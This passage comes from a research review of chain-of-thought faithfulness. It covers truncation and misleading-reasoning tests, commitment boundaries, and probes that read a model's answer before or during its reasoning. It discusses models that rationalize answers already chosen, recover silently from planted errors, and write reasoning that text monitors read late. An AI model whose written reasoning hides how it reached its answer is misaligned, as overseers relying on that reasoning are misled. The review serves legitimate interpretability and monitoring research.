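The ellipsis flipped at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 model-task pairs. Misleading reasoning flipped more answers than the ellipsis did in all but one pair, and it flipped more than half of the answers on the anachronisms task for every model.

The results differ because the two tests measure different things. With the ellipsis, the model has only the prompt to go on, so an unchanged answer shows that the prompt was enough. With misleading reasoning, the text contradicts the prompt, so the result shows which of them influences the answer more. For example, one of the anachronism questions describes a soldier named Ralph speaking into his iPhone at Iwo Jima. A model can recognize the anachronism without writing anything, so it doesn't need its reasoning. But it may still follow the text in front of it if that text implies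 that soldiers carried such phones in 1945.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes this as the difference between necessary and sufficient reasoning. The text may be enough to support the answer and accompany it almost every time, even though the model answers from the prompt. The paper treats necessity as what distinguishes real reasoning from rationalization, and Cox and colleagues likewise treat the ellipsis as the direct test of whether the answer came first. But that test only shows what the model does when it has no text to use.

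Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis also does more than remove it. Gemma 2 9B flipped 52% of its sports answers, but it scored 77.8% on sports when asked to answer directly and 89.0% with reasoning, so without reasoning it should fail on at most about 25% of the questions it gets right with reasoning. The other flips probably come from the format, in which four worked examples with full reasoning precede a response that contains only dots.

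On logical deduction, the format seems to have helped instead. Qwen 2.5 3B's scores with and without reasoning imply that at least 13% of its answers should have flipped, but none of the 50 did. The worked examples may have taught the model something about the task that the direct-answer prompt left out.

The samples are also small. With 50 responses, a measured rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 21%. And because every response was correct to begin with, the results don't show how readily the models change wrong answers.

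### A single wrong step

Cox and colleagues replaced the whole text and asked for an answer immediately, which gave the model no chance to recover. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) instead took 7,691 correct responses from Gemma 2 9B, altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue writing.

The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The model's ordinary accuracy fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%. Jia and Mu conclude that a model depends more on its written reasoning when the task is harder for that model.

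The type of error could also have explained the pattern, because the researchers altered numbers and operators in GSM8K but inserted false claims, such as a sentence ruling out the correct option, in the other two sets. They therefore tested the missing combinations. False claims led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time on GSM8K, while altered numbers did so 64.5% of the time on the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. This is good evidence that difficulty matters more than the type of error. The 40.9% figure may be too high, because human annotators reclassified 40% of one group of BIG-Bench cases as ones where the model had bypassed the planted step.

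Jia and Mu also argue that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning, so a monitor can learn nothing from the text. Their experiment does not show this, because a model that recovers from one wrong number may still be relying on the rest of its reasoning. It still has the correct steps before the error and can write more correct steps afterwards.

It is also unclear how often the models recovered from the error without mentioning it, rather than correcting it openly. An AI judge classified the recoveries, and the share it labelled silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how the researchers worded its instructions. That wording did not affect the count of wrong answers.

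The chance to recover may explain why anachronisms, which these models judge well without reasoning, were so easy to overturn in the other experiment. It may also explain some results for reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the outputs of a reasoning model, carried fewer planted errors through to its answer. *RFEval* (2026) fed altered reasoning to reasoning models and found that adding reinforcement learning after supervised training consistently lowered faithfulness scores in both model families it compared. Some models, including gpt-oss, often departed from the altered text as soon as they began writing their own. A model that has learned to check its work may drop a planted error without mentioning it. This makes its answers more reliable but lowers its score on a test that measures whether the new text follows from the old.

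On easy tasks, the answers of newer and larger models also depend only weakly on the written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested individual reasoning steps from 16 frontier models on GSM8K and on judging the sentiment of short texts. For most general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary for the answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% of steps were necessary on GSM8K. Such models can largely do these tasks without reasoning, and even on a hard problem a model can often reconstruct one missing step from the steps around it.

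### How strongly the model leans before it reasons

Contrary reasoning overturns some answers and not others, and the strength of the model's first leaning is one reason. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measured this leaning in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers calculated the probability *Pᵢ* that the model gave to each of *n* options without reasoning, then the normalized entropy of those probabilities:

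*H* = −(1 / log *n*) × Σ *Pᵢ* log *Pᵢ*

*H* is 0 when the model gives all the probability to one option and 1 when all options are equally likely. With five options, *H* is 0.14 if the model gives 96% to one and 1% to each of the others, and 0.88 if the probabilities are 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%.

They then had Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B answer questions using each other's reasoning. They kept only the questions where the reasoning was enough to reach an answer and that answer differed from the receiving model's own first choice. The table shows how often the receiving model followed the reasoning.

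| Questions | Reader | Strong leaning (%) | Medium (%) | Weak leaning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | OLMo 2 7B | 50 | 64 | 78 |
| Common sense | Mistral 7B | 51 | 72 | 83 |
| Social situations | OLMo 2 7B | 42 | 43 | 57 |
| Social situations | Mistral 7B | 38 | 57 | 70 |

So a strong first answer resists contrary reasoning, but it still gives way about 40% to 50% of the time.

Mistral's reasoning also differed when it strongly favoured its first answer to a common-sense question. The reasoning was shorter, contained more in favour of the option it supported and less about why the others were wrong, and supported the first answer more often. All of this would be expected from rationalization, but a model that honestly worked out an obvious answer would also write short, one-sided reasoning. A correlation cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

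The strength of a model's initial leaning does not fully explain the results of Cox and colleagues either. Before any reasoning, probes could predict their models' answers almost perfectly on both the anachronism and social norm tasks, yet misleading text overturned 52–78% of answers on the first and only 10–38% on the second. Perhaps it is easier to write a convincing false statement about when something existed than about whether an action is acceptable.

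### Locating the commitment boundary

Lanham and colleagues truncated reasoning that was only a few sentences long. Reasoning models write far more, so forced answering can show in detail how an answer forms. Scalena and colleagues applied this method to gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions.

After each sentence, they cut the reasoning, inserted the marker that normally ends it, and added a fixed phrase asking for the answer. The model then had up to 64 tokens to reply, always choosing the most probable token. A program compared the reply with the answer the model gave after its full reasoning, treating equivalent forms such as 3/2 and 1.5 as the same. If *Aᵢ* is the forced answer after sentence *i*, and *Aₙ* is the answer after all *n* sentences, the commitment boundary is:

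*i*\* = the smallest *i* for which *Aⱼ* = *Aₙ* at every *j* ≥ *i*

Suppose the forced answers after each of six sentences are 12, 49, 30, 49, 49 and 49. The boundary is at sentence 4. The 49 at sentence 2 doesn't count, because the answer changed to 30 at sentence 3.

The researchers also tracked the probability of the final answer's first token, which often jumped within a single sentence. This measure fails when a wrong guess begins with the same token as the final answer, as 420 and 49 can. They excluded these cases, which were rare in most settings but occurred at a rate of 57% for Gemma 4 on AIME problems.

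The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task's difficulty, and Gemma 4 typically reached it much earlier than gpt-oss-20b. The wording of the reasoning gives little sign of the boundary. Sentences opened with words like "wait" and "but" about as often after it as before, so these words are not evidence that the answer is still unsettled.

The text before the boundary affects the answer more than the text after it. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's AIME solutions, 61% of the answers survived, compared with 95% when they altered the same share after it. The earlier text therefore helped to produce the answer, although the model could often recover from the changes.

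The study excluded all questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning. This suits a study of how reasoning produces answers, but these are the questions on which the model is most likely to rationalize from the first sentence. Including them would have moved the average boundary earlier. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model has its answer from the start.

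Scalena and colleagues then trained probes to find the boundary from activations, without forcing any answers. At the end of each sentence, a probe takes as input the activations for that sentence and a window of recent ones, and assigns one of three labels: no guess yet, an intermediate guess, or the final guess. The researchers trained the probes only on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On held-out MATH-500 problems, the best probes marked the boundary too early in 5–7% of responses and never missed it entirely. On the other datasets they usually found it more than 90% of the time, but for Qwen3-14B they marked it too early in up to 21% of responses.

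The probe can also be used to decide when to stop the model. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first "final guess" label saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of its full accuracy. Waiting for five such labels in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. The rule transferred less well to logic puzzles, where it saved only 6% of the tokens and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

So the activations contain a usable signal of when the model's answer stops changing. But the probe's training labels came from forced answers, so any flaw in that method also affects the probe.

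### Does a forced answer show what the model thinks?

A model forced to give an answer must produce one, even if it has not reached one yet. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested what happens when these forced answers agree. They saved complete solutions that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B had written for competition mathematics problems, then requested an answer at many points in each one. Because the solutions were already finished, the requests could not influence them.

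In half of the solutions, the forced answers first agreed within the first tenth of the text. The answer they agreed on was correct 27.5% of the time, while the same solutions ended with the correct answer 85.2% of the time. On one problem, the DeepSeek model gave the answer 37 when forced to answer, ten times in a row, then went on to reach the correct answer, 46.

The model could have settled on these wrong answers and later revised them. To check, Mo and colleagues asked for the answer at the same points in two different wordings. If the model already had an answer, it should give the same reply to both. The two replies differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the text and 16% of the time in the final third.

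Two annotators also read 134 cases in which agreement had led to a stop on a wrong answer. They judged that the model had settled on that answer in 24.6% of cases, that it had not converged on any answer in 56.7%, and that the format of the reply caused the rest. These cases came from one exploratory run with a low token limit, so the shares may differ elsewhere. Still, many early forced answers on hard mathematics seem to be placeholders that the model gives only because it was asked for an answer.

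This problem affects the commitment boundary less than it affects a rule that stops the model as it writes. By definition, the forced answers must match the final one through to the end, so ten replies of 37 followed by 46 would not count as commitment. The boundary's exact position could still depend on the wording of the request. Scalena and colleagues accept that their answer phrase pushes the model to commit when it might otherwise have kept deliberating. The same caution applies to the forced answers that Boppana and colleagues collected.

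The model's confidence in an answer was a better guide to when to stop reasoning than agreement among its answers. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 stopping rules based on agreement, and none met any of their three preset standards for accuracy and savings. A method called DEER, which stops the reasoning at a natural break if the model gives a trial answer a high probability, met all three. At the setting that met the strictest accuracy standard, it saved 28% of the tokens and lost 0.3 points of accuracy. A more cautious setting saved 21% with no loss. This is a reason to record the probability of a forced answer as well as the answer itself.

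A different problem arises when the model keeps reasoning after the cut. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the end-of-thinking marker partway through the reasoning of four models, then let them write freely. Sometimes the model kept reasoning where its answer should have been, then wrote a second marker. When DEER chose the stopping point, this happened in an average of 1.3% of responses for Qwen3-14B and 33.9% for QwQ-32B across five benchmarks.

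In tests on MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did not resume reasoning when it had ended its reasoning by itself. When the cut removed more than 90% of the reasoning, the model resumed in about 40% of cases. On AIME problems, the resumed reasoning had a median length of 4,674 tokens.

This hidden continuation can make shortened reasoning look more sufficient than it was. Koh and colleagues increased the attention that later tokens paid to the inserted marker, which made the model much less likely to resume reasoning. Accuracy then fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on the MATH-500 responses that had originally resumed. It rose slightly on the rest, so the intervention did not simply make the model worse. Some of the correct answers had evidently depended on reasoning written after the marker.

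The model can do little further reasoning in the boundary study, because its forced answer starts from a fixed phrase and is limited to 64 tokens. It cannot do any in the multiple-choice tests from 2023, since the researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. But a tighter limit also makes an undecided model more likely to give a placeholder. Changing the wording of the request can reveal placeholders, and checking for resumed reasoning can reveal answers that did not come from the shortened text.

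## Reading the answer from activations before the reasoning begins

When a model is forced to answer before reasoning, the request itself may prompt it to work out an answer, so we can't be sure it already had one. A probe avoids this problem because it doesn't require an extra request. The model reasons and answers as usual, and the researcher then tests whether its activations from just before the reasoning predict the answer. If they do, the model had information about its eventual answer before it started reasoning.

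### Building the probe

Cox and colleagues built a separate probe for each model and task, in four steps:

1. Run the model on 500 training questions, let it reason, and record whether it ends with yes or no.
2. For each question, save the activation vector at the colon of "Let's think step by step:".
3. Average the vectors for the questions the model answered yes, do the same for the questions it answered no, and subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average. The result is the direction *w*.
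4. Run the model on 500 new questions, and score each one by how closely its vector *x* at the colon points along *w*.

The score is the cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by their lengths:

cos(*x*, *w*) = (*x* · *w*) / (|*x*| |*w*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The researchers repeated the procedure at every layer and kept the layer with the highest AUC.

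Suppose that each vector had only two numbers. On four training questions, the model answers yes twice, with activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), and no twice, with activations (1, 3) and (1, 5). The averages are (3, 2) for yes and (1, 4) for no, so *w* is (2, −2). Five new questions then get these scores:

| Question | Activations | Model's later answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 1) | yes | 0.45 |
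| Q | (2, 1) | yes | 0.32 |
| R | (1, 2) | yes | −0.32 |
| S | (3, 2) | no | 0.20 |
| T | (1, 3) | no | −0.45 |

Three yeses and two noes make six yes-no pairs. P and Q both score higher than S and T, which gives four correct pairs. R scores higher than T but lower than S, so the total is five out of six and the AUC is 0.83. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cutoff between yes and no.

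The prompt lists yes and no as options A and B in random order, so the researchers converted each letter back to yes or no before averaging. Otherwise, the direction might have reflected only a preference for one letter.

Simple averages are also a sensible choice with so little data. A classifier that fits a weight to each of the 3,584 numbers in a Gemma 2 9B vector can nearly always separate 500 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Choosing the best layer on the same questions used to compute the reported AUC inflates it, but this should add a few hundredths at most, because the standard error of an AUC near 0.7 is about 0.02 with 500 test questions.

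### Results on four yes-or-no tasks

The table shows the AUC of each probe, followed by the number of percentage points that reasoning added to the model's accuracy.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 / +4.1 | 0.999 / +0.4 | 0.988 / −10.4 | 0.996 / 0.0 | 1.000 / +11.8 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 / −0.2 | 0.878 / +24.2 | 0.707 / +3.4 | 0.690 / +10.8 | 0.778 / +10.2 |
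| Social norms | 0.996 / +2.6 | 0.996 / −1.2 | 0.993 / −0.4 | 0.998 / −1.4 | 0.998 / −0.6 |
| Sports | 0.924 / +9.2 | 0.956 / +11.2 | 0.808 / +7.8 | 0.903 / +11.2 | 0.961 / +7.4 |

The AUC is above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 cases. On anachronisms and social norms, the probes rank almost every pair of questions correctly before the model starts to reason. They do worse on logical deduction, where the probes for three of the five models rank only about 70% of pairs correctly. A typical logical deduction question states that a blue book is to the right of an orange one, which is to the right of a black one, and asks whether the black book is leftmost.

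Cox and colleagues attribute this to how much the models need their reasoning. Reasoning helps most on logical deduction, so the models probably work out the answer as they write, and the activations at the colon contain little information about it. The averages for the four tasks roughly fit this explanation. Reasoning adds almost nothing on social norms and about one point on anachronisms, the two tasks with near-perfect probes.

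The sports results fit this pattern less well. Reasoning added about as many points on average on sports (9.4) as on logical deduction (9.7), and three of the five models gained more on sports. Yet all five probes did better on sports than on logical deduction. The pattern also reverses within logical deduction, where Gemma 2 9B gained by far the most from reasoning and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest.

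Randomness in the models' answers could account for part of this. Gemma 2 2B answered only 62% of the logic questions correctly, so many of its answers may have been nearly random, and no probe could predict those before the reasoning starts. Gemma 2 9B was right 90% of the time and presumably gave the same answer more consistently. Running each question many times would show how much of the shortfall comes from random answers and how much from answers the model had yet to work out.

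A gain in accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the answer was available in advance. Qwen 2.5 7B's score on anachronisms rose from 75.2% to 87.0% with reasoning, so its answers with and without reasoning must have differed on at least 11.8% of the questions. But the probe used activations at the colon, before the reasoning began, and predicted the answers the model gave after reasoning almost perfectly. Either those activations held information that the model doesn't use when it answers directly, or the prompt for direct answers, which had different instructions and examples, made the model worse at the task.

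The type of question probably matters more than the gain. A model can match a player to a sport while reading the question, but the logic questions require it to combine several relations between objects it has not seen before.

### Evidence from reasoning models

Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. Its AUC was again above 0.9 on anachronisms but considerably lower than the other models' on the remaining three tasks. The researchers suggest that reasoning models mostly choose their answers while writing, as one might expect if training rewarded them for reasoning that leads to correct answers.

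One model is weak evidence for a claim about all reasoning models, and other results complicate that claim. Boppana and colleagues trained probes on DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, using multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. The successful probes, at layers 20 to 60, predicted the model's final answer significantly better than chance while it was still reading the question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer became readable much more gradually. The researchers believe this is because the questions are harder, but it could also be because they trained the probes on MMLU, since probes often lose accuracy on a new dataset.

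### Deciding whether to call a tool

Some of the strongest results for reasoning models concern actions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how a model decides whether to call a tool, an outside program such as a search engine or weather service. Each prompt contains a user's request and usually a list of available tools. The model reasons, then calls a tool or responds in another way, such as answering directly, asking for missing details or explaining that it can't help.

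In one case, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B reasons that changing the volume won't play anything and tells the user it can't play the song. The researchers wanted to know whether they could already read that outcome from the model's activations before the first word of its reasoning.

The experiments tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. When2Call has nearly 4,000 examples, and the right response is a tool call in about 57% of them. The other benchmark, built for the study from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple requests that the listed tools can handle with requests that they can't.

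Their probe was a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the activation vector *x* and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

P(tool call) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*w* · *x*))

Here training chooses *w* to make the probabilities match what the model did. To guard against overfitting, the researchers split the examples into five parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four. They trained a separate probe at each of nine positions, including the last token of the prompt, several positions set as percentages of the reasoning's length, and the marker that ends the reasoning.

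At the last token of the prompt, the probe's AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.90 in the other. It fell sharply about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The probes before and at the end of the reasoning made the same prediction more than 80% of the time, and the later prediction almost always matched what the model did.

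If two unrelated readings each predicted a tool call 57% of the time, they would agree on about 51% of examples by chance, so 80% agreement is a strong relationship. The readings still differ on up to a fifth of the examples. In some of those the model may have changed course as it reasoned, and in others the early probe may have been wrong, but we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

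Gpt-oss-20b was also highly predictable before its reasoning began on both benchmarks, at medium and high reasoning effort, although its early readings agreed less often with the final ones. Cox and colleagues had trouble predicting the same model's answers on three of their four tasks. Their probes were simpler, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the result depends on what the model has to decide as well as on how it was trained.

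Tool decisions may also be unusually easy to predict. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, so a probe that detected only this would get those examples right.

### What the early dip could mean

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty that the reasoning introduces, perhaps as a way for the model to check its first inclination. On this account, the model leans towards an action, reconsiders it, and usually returns to it.

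The dip shows that a simple probe can read less about the answer from the current token, not that the model has lost the information. Every later token can still draw on the activations at the end of the prompt. Given enough training data, a probe that read both the end of the prompt and the current token would therefore do at least as well at the 5% point as before the reasoning began.

That could happen without any change in the model's inclination. The last token of the prompt and the marker that ends the reasoning are the same in every example, but the token at the 5% point varies between responses. In the "Baby Shark" example, it falls in the opening sentence, where Qwen3-4B is still repeating the user's request. Activations at that point also help produce the next few words, and differences between sentences may obscure any information the activations hold about the tool call.

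A third possibility is that probes at different positions are tested on different examples. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained probes after a fixed number of reasoning tokens to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Accuracy dropped on harder questions, which David attributes to selection, because hard questions make up a larger share of long responses. If only long responses reach a given token, the probe there is tested on harder questions than the probe at the start. This should not affect the tool-call results, since every response has a point 5% of the way through and the same examples can be used at each position.

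Forcing the model to act at the 5% point would help decide between the other two explanations. If it made the same choice there as at the end, the inclination had persisted and the probe had missed it. If its choices became less consistent, the reasoning had probably unsettled them.

### Arithmetic that the model has to work out

On problems that need several steps, probes find much less. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine models from the Qwen, Yi, Llama and Mistral families short problems like this one:

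A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

The models wrote out the solution in a set format, one small equation at a time: B = 2 + 3, then B = 5, then A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5 and A = 6. The researchers trained probes to read the value of each variable at every token and layer. This is harder than separating yes from no, because the probe has to identify the digit.

B needs only one addition, and A depends on B. If the models computed B while reading the prompt, a probe should be able to read it before the reasoning starts. The best probe accuracy for B before that point ranged from 29% for Mistral-Nemo 12B to 67% for Qwen 2.5 32B. For A, it ranged from 18% to 26%. Six of the nine models had an accuracy of 17.8% or 17.9% for A, so their probes probably did little more than predict the most common answer.

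Once the models began to write, the probes' accuracy for both variables rose to 100% in nearly every model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, B became readable just before the model wrote the 5, and A just before it wrote the 6. On the easiest problems, where B needs no calculation, the probes read it perfectly while the model was still processing the prompt, which shows that they can also find a value that is present before the writing starts.

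The first version of this paper, from 2024, concluded instead that models solve the one-step parts before they start reasoning and leave only the harder parts for later. In the revised version, accuracy for B before the reasoning was only 50.5% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The revision keeps the sums used in testing out of the probe's training data. Kudo and colleagues don't say that this caused the change, but it is a likely reason. There are a limited number of sums of two single digits, and a probe trained on "2 + 3" labelled 5 can give the right answer whether or not the model has added anything.

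The revised accuracies of 50% and 67% on sums the probe has never seen are still well above chance, so the activations already hold partial information about B. To find out whether the model uses it, the researchers copied activations from a run on one problem into a run on another and checked whether the output changed to match the first problem. In Qwen 2.5 7B, copying the activations for "B = 2 + 3" in the prompt had almost no effect on the 5 that the model wrote later, but copying those for the same equation in the written solution did. When the model later wrote A = 1 + 5, it took the 5 from the "B = 5" it had just written instead of adding 2 and 3 again. In the other model families, the prompt weakly influenced the value of B.

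How much a model works out in advance may depend on how long its response will be. Kudo and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 7B with two shorter formats, one in which it wrote only the intermediate value and the answer, and another in which it gave the answer immediately.

| Format | B readable before the output (%) | A readable before the output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full equations | 50.5 | 17.9 |
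| Intermediate value, then answer | 69.7 | 34.8 |
| Answer only | 69.1 | 40.8 |

The model still got 77.8% of the problems right with no written steps, so it could usually do both additions without writing them out. But when the examples in the prompt showed a full solution, its activations held little sign of the answer before the reasoning began. Forced answering would overstate how early the model settles on an answer here, because it tests whether the model can find the answer on demand, not whether it has already found it.

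This is consistent with the high scores on anachronisms and social norms. Kudo and colleagues point out that a model can answer such questions from general knowledge, and that the earlier probes did poorly on logical deduction, the task most like theirs. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that probes on a counting task did no better than guessing until the count was nearly complete. In *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought*, probes on small Qwen 1.5 models also barely beat chance on simple maths questions until the model had calculated the answer in its text.

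### A readable tendency is not yet a decision

A probe can often read the answer from a model's activations before the reasoning begins if the model can answer the question from memory, but usually can't if the question takes several steps. In the first case, the result supports the claim that prompts producing activations like these usually lead to a particular answer, but it doesn't establish that the model has already decided.

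The probe assigned the "Baby Shark" prompt a 0.16 probability of ending in a tool call. If the probe is well calibrated, about 16 in every 100 prompts with that score end in one. The score doesn't show whether a call on this prompt is already ruled out or still undecided.

A probe can also read facts about a prompt that the model doesn't act on. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions without tools and labelled each question by whether the model failed. They then trained a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would fail, and so need a tool. The probe's AUC on new questions was between 0.89 and 0.96.

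When tools were available, the same models called them whether they needed them or not. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy questions, which most models can answer without tools. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to reason first about whether it needed a tool, it often wrote that it would call one and then failed to produce a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

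When Sun and colleagues used the probe's reading to start each response with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. This suggests that the models had not been using the information well by themselves, and Sun and colleagues describe it as knowledge that the models fail to act on. The probe was not detecting a decision, because the models often did something other than what it indicated.

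This affects how to read the tool-call results in reasoning models. Esakkiraja and colleagues labelled their examples by what the model did, which is the right target for finding a decision. But a competent model mostly calls tools when it needs them, so a probe that detects only the need for a tool would also predict most of its calls. The same doubt applies to yes-or-no questions that the model usually gets right, and to probes that predict other behaviour before the reasoning starts. For example, *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will go on to justify an answer hinted at in the prompt.

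The most informative examples are those where the model's action doesn't match the need for a tool, such as when it sends an easy sum to a calculator. A probe that still predicted the action on these examples would be much closer to reading a decision.

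## Reading the answer while the reasoning is being written

A probe that always reads the colon at the end of the prompt has an advantage because that token is the same for every question. To track an answer through the reasoning, a researcher has to probe tokens that vary between responses. Any one of these tokens may contain little information about the answer, which is one possible explanation for the early dip in the tool-call readings.

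Boppana and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would finally choose on exam questions. A linear probe that read one token at a time was right only 31.9% of the time, averaged over all positions, compared with about 25% for guessing. An attention probe, which reads every token up to a given point, was right 88.0% of the time.

### How an attention probe works

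An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token and what each token's activations indicate about the answer. Let *xₜ* be the activation vector at token *t*. The probe has a vector *q*, which scores each token for relevance, and a matrix *W*, which turns a token's activations into one score per option. It computes:

*aₜ* = *e*^(*q* · *xₜ*) / Σₛ *e*^(*q* · *xₛ*)

*z* = Σₜ *aₜ* (*W xₜ*)

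The weights *aₜ* add up to 1, so *z* is a weighted average of the option scores from all the tokens so far. A last step converts *z* into a probability for each option.

Suppose there are two options and three tokens, with relevance scores of 0, 3 and 0. The first token gives option A a score of 1 and option B a score of 0, the second gives them 0 and 4, and the third gives them 2 and 0. The weights are 0.045, 0.909 and 0.045, so the weighted average scores are 0.14 for A and 3.64 for B, and the probe gives B a probability of 97%. A probe that read only the last token would have given A a probability of 88%.

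To train the probe, the researchers cut each response at random points and gave the probe only the activations before the cut, with the model's final answer as the label. A probe trained only on complete responses could learn to rely on the last few sentences, where the model states its answer, and would then be useless earlier in the response. Training with random cuts lets the probe run on any opening stretch of a response, so it produces four probabilities that change as the reasoning continues.

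The 88% average includes late positions, where the answer is often already in the text. But even if the probe were always right in the second half of each response, it would have to be right 76% of the time in the first half to average 88%.

With pooling, however, the probe might work out an answer that the model has not yet reached. The activations at each option could hold a rough judgement of how good that option is, and a weighted average could then pick out the best one before the model had compared them. To check that the probe wasn't solving the task itself, Boppana and colleagues trained another on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. That control is weak, because a probe trained on random labels should fail on new questions however much it can compute. The forced answers are more reassuring, because early in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the same questions, when the probe and the forced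 answer disagreed, the forced answer matched the model's final choice more often.

A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. With a learning rate 100 times smaller, the same attention probe scored 25.5%, no better than guessing, on activations that clearly contained the answer.

### Easy and hard questions

The main experiment used DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam set, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond. Boppana and colleagues trained the probes only on MMLU-Redux, then tested them on 528 new questions from that set and 157 from GPQA-Diamond.

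At each point in the reasoning, they compared three predictions of the model's final choice: the probe's, the model's own forced answer, and a text monitor's prediction from the reasoning so far. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the first step, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

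One MMLU-Redux question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

Boppana and colleagues first describe performativity as the gap in accuracy between the monitor and either of the other methods, but they report how much faster the monitor's accuracy rises. They fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, calculated its slope at every 5% of the reasoning, and averaged the differences between the slopes.

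| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Measuring the difference in slopes can give a different result from measuring the gap itself. If position runs from 0 at the start of the reasoning to 1 at the end, a curve's average slope equals its total rise. As long as one curve is steeper throughout, the measure equals the gap at the start minus the gap at the end. If the monitor rises from 15% to 95% while the probe rises from 85% to 95%, the result is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, the whole initial gap. But if the probe starts and finishes 30 points ahead, the result is 0, even though the model's activations were ahead of its text throughout.

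DeepSeek-R1's value of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore means that the gap hardly changed. Some information about the final choice was already available at the start of the reasoning, when the probe, the forced answer, or both matched that choice on 60% of the questions. With two independent random guesses, at least one would match on 44%.

The contrast between easy and hard questions is also much sharper for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose figure on GPQA-Diamond is about half its figure on MMLU-Redux. The probe transferred poorly to GPT-OSS's harder questions, averaging 50.7%, but forced answering, which needs no training, shows the same pattern.

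### What the gap measures

The probe and the forced answer always pick one of four letters. The monitor can abstain, and is instructed to do so unless the text clearly leans toward one option. A review of the options counts as neutral. The monitor's accuracy therefore depends on when the model states a preference. A model that recognizes the right option at once, but checks the other three before saying so, would produce the same gap as one that only appears to deliberate.

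The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled responses, while the monitor had only a page of instructions. A classifier trained on the text alone, with the same cuts and labels, would be a fairer baseline. It might find cues in the wording that a cautious reader would not count as a commitment.

A gap in average accuracy doesn't show that any particular answer was settled. The paper comes closer by counting responses in which the probe started with at least 90% confidence in one option and never fell below that level. By this fairly strict test, the answer was settled from the start in 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses (41%) and 124 of 514 GPT-OSS responses (24%) on MMLU-Redux, where questions mostly need recall. The test shows only that the answer was readable and stable, not that it caused the final choice.

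In their summary of the work, Boppana and colleagues say that "performative" is not an accusation of deception. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that cooperative speakers are truthful, relevant, brief and clear. Training for correct answers tends to reward reasoning that is true and relevant, but it does little to reward being brief or stating an answer as soon as the model has one. A monitor designed for a cooperative speaker will therefore often detect the answer late.

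### Larger models settle earlier

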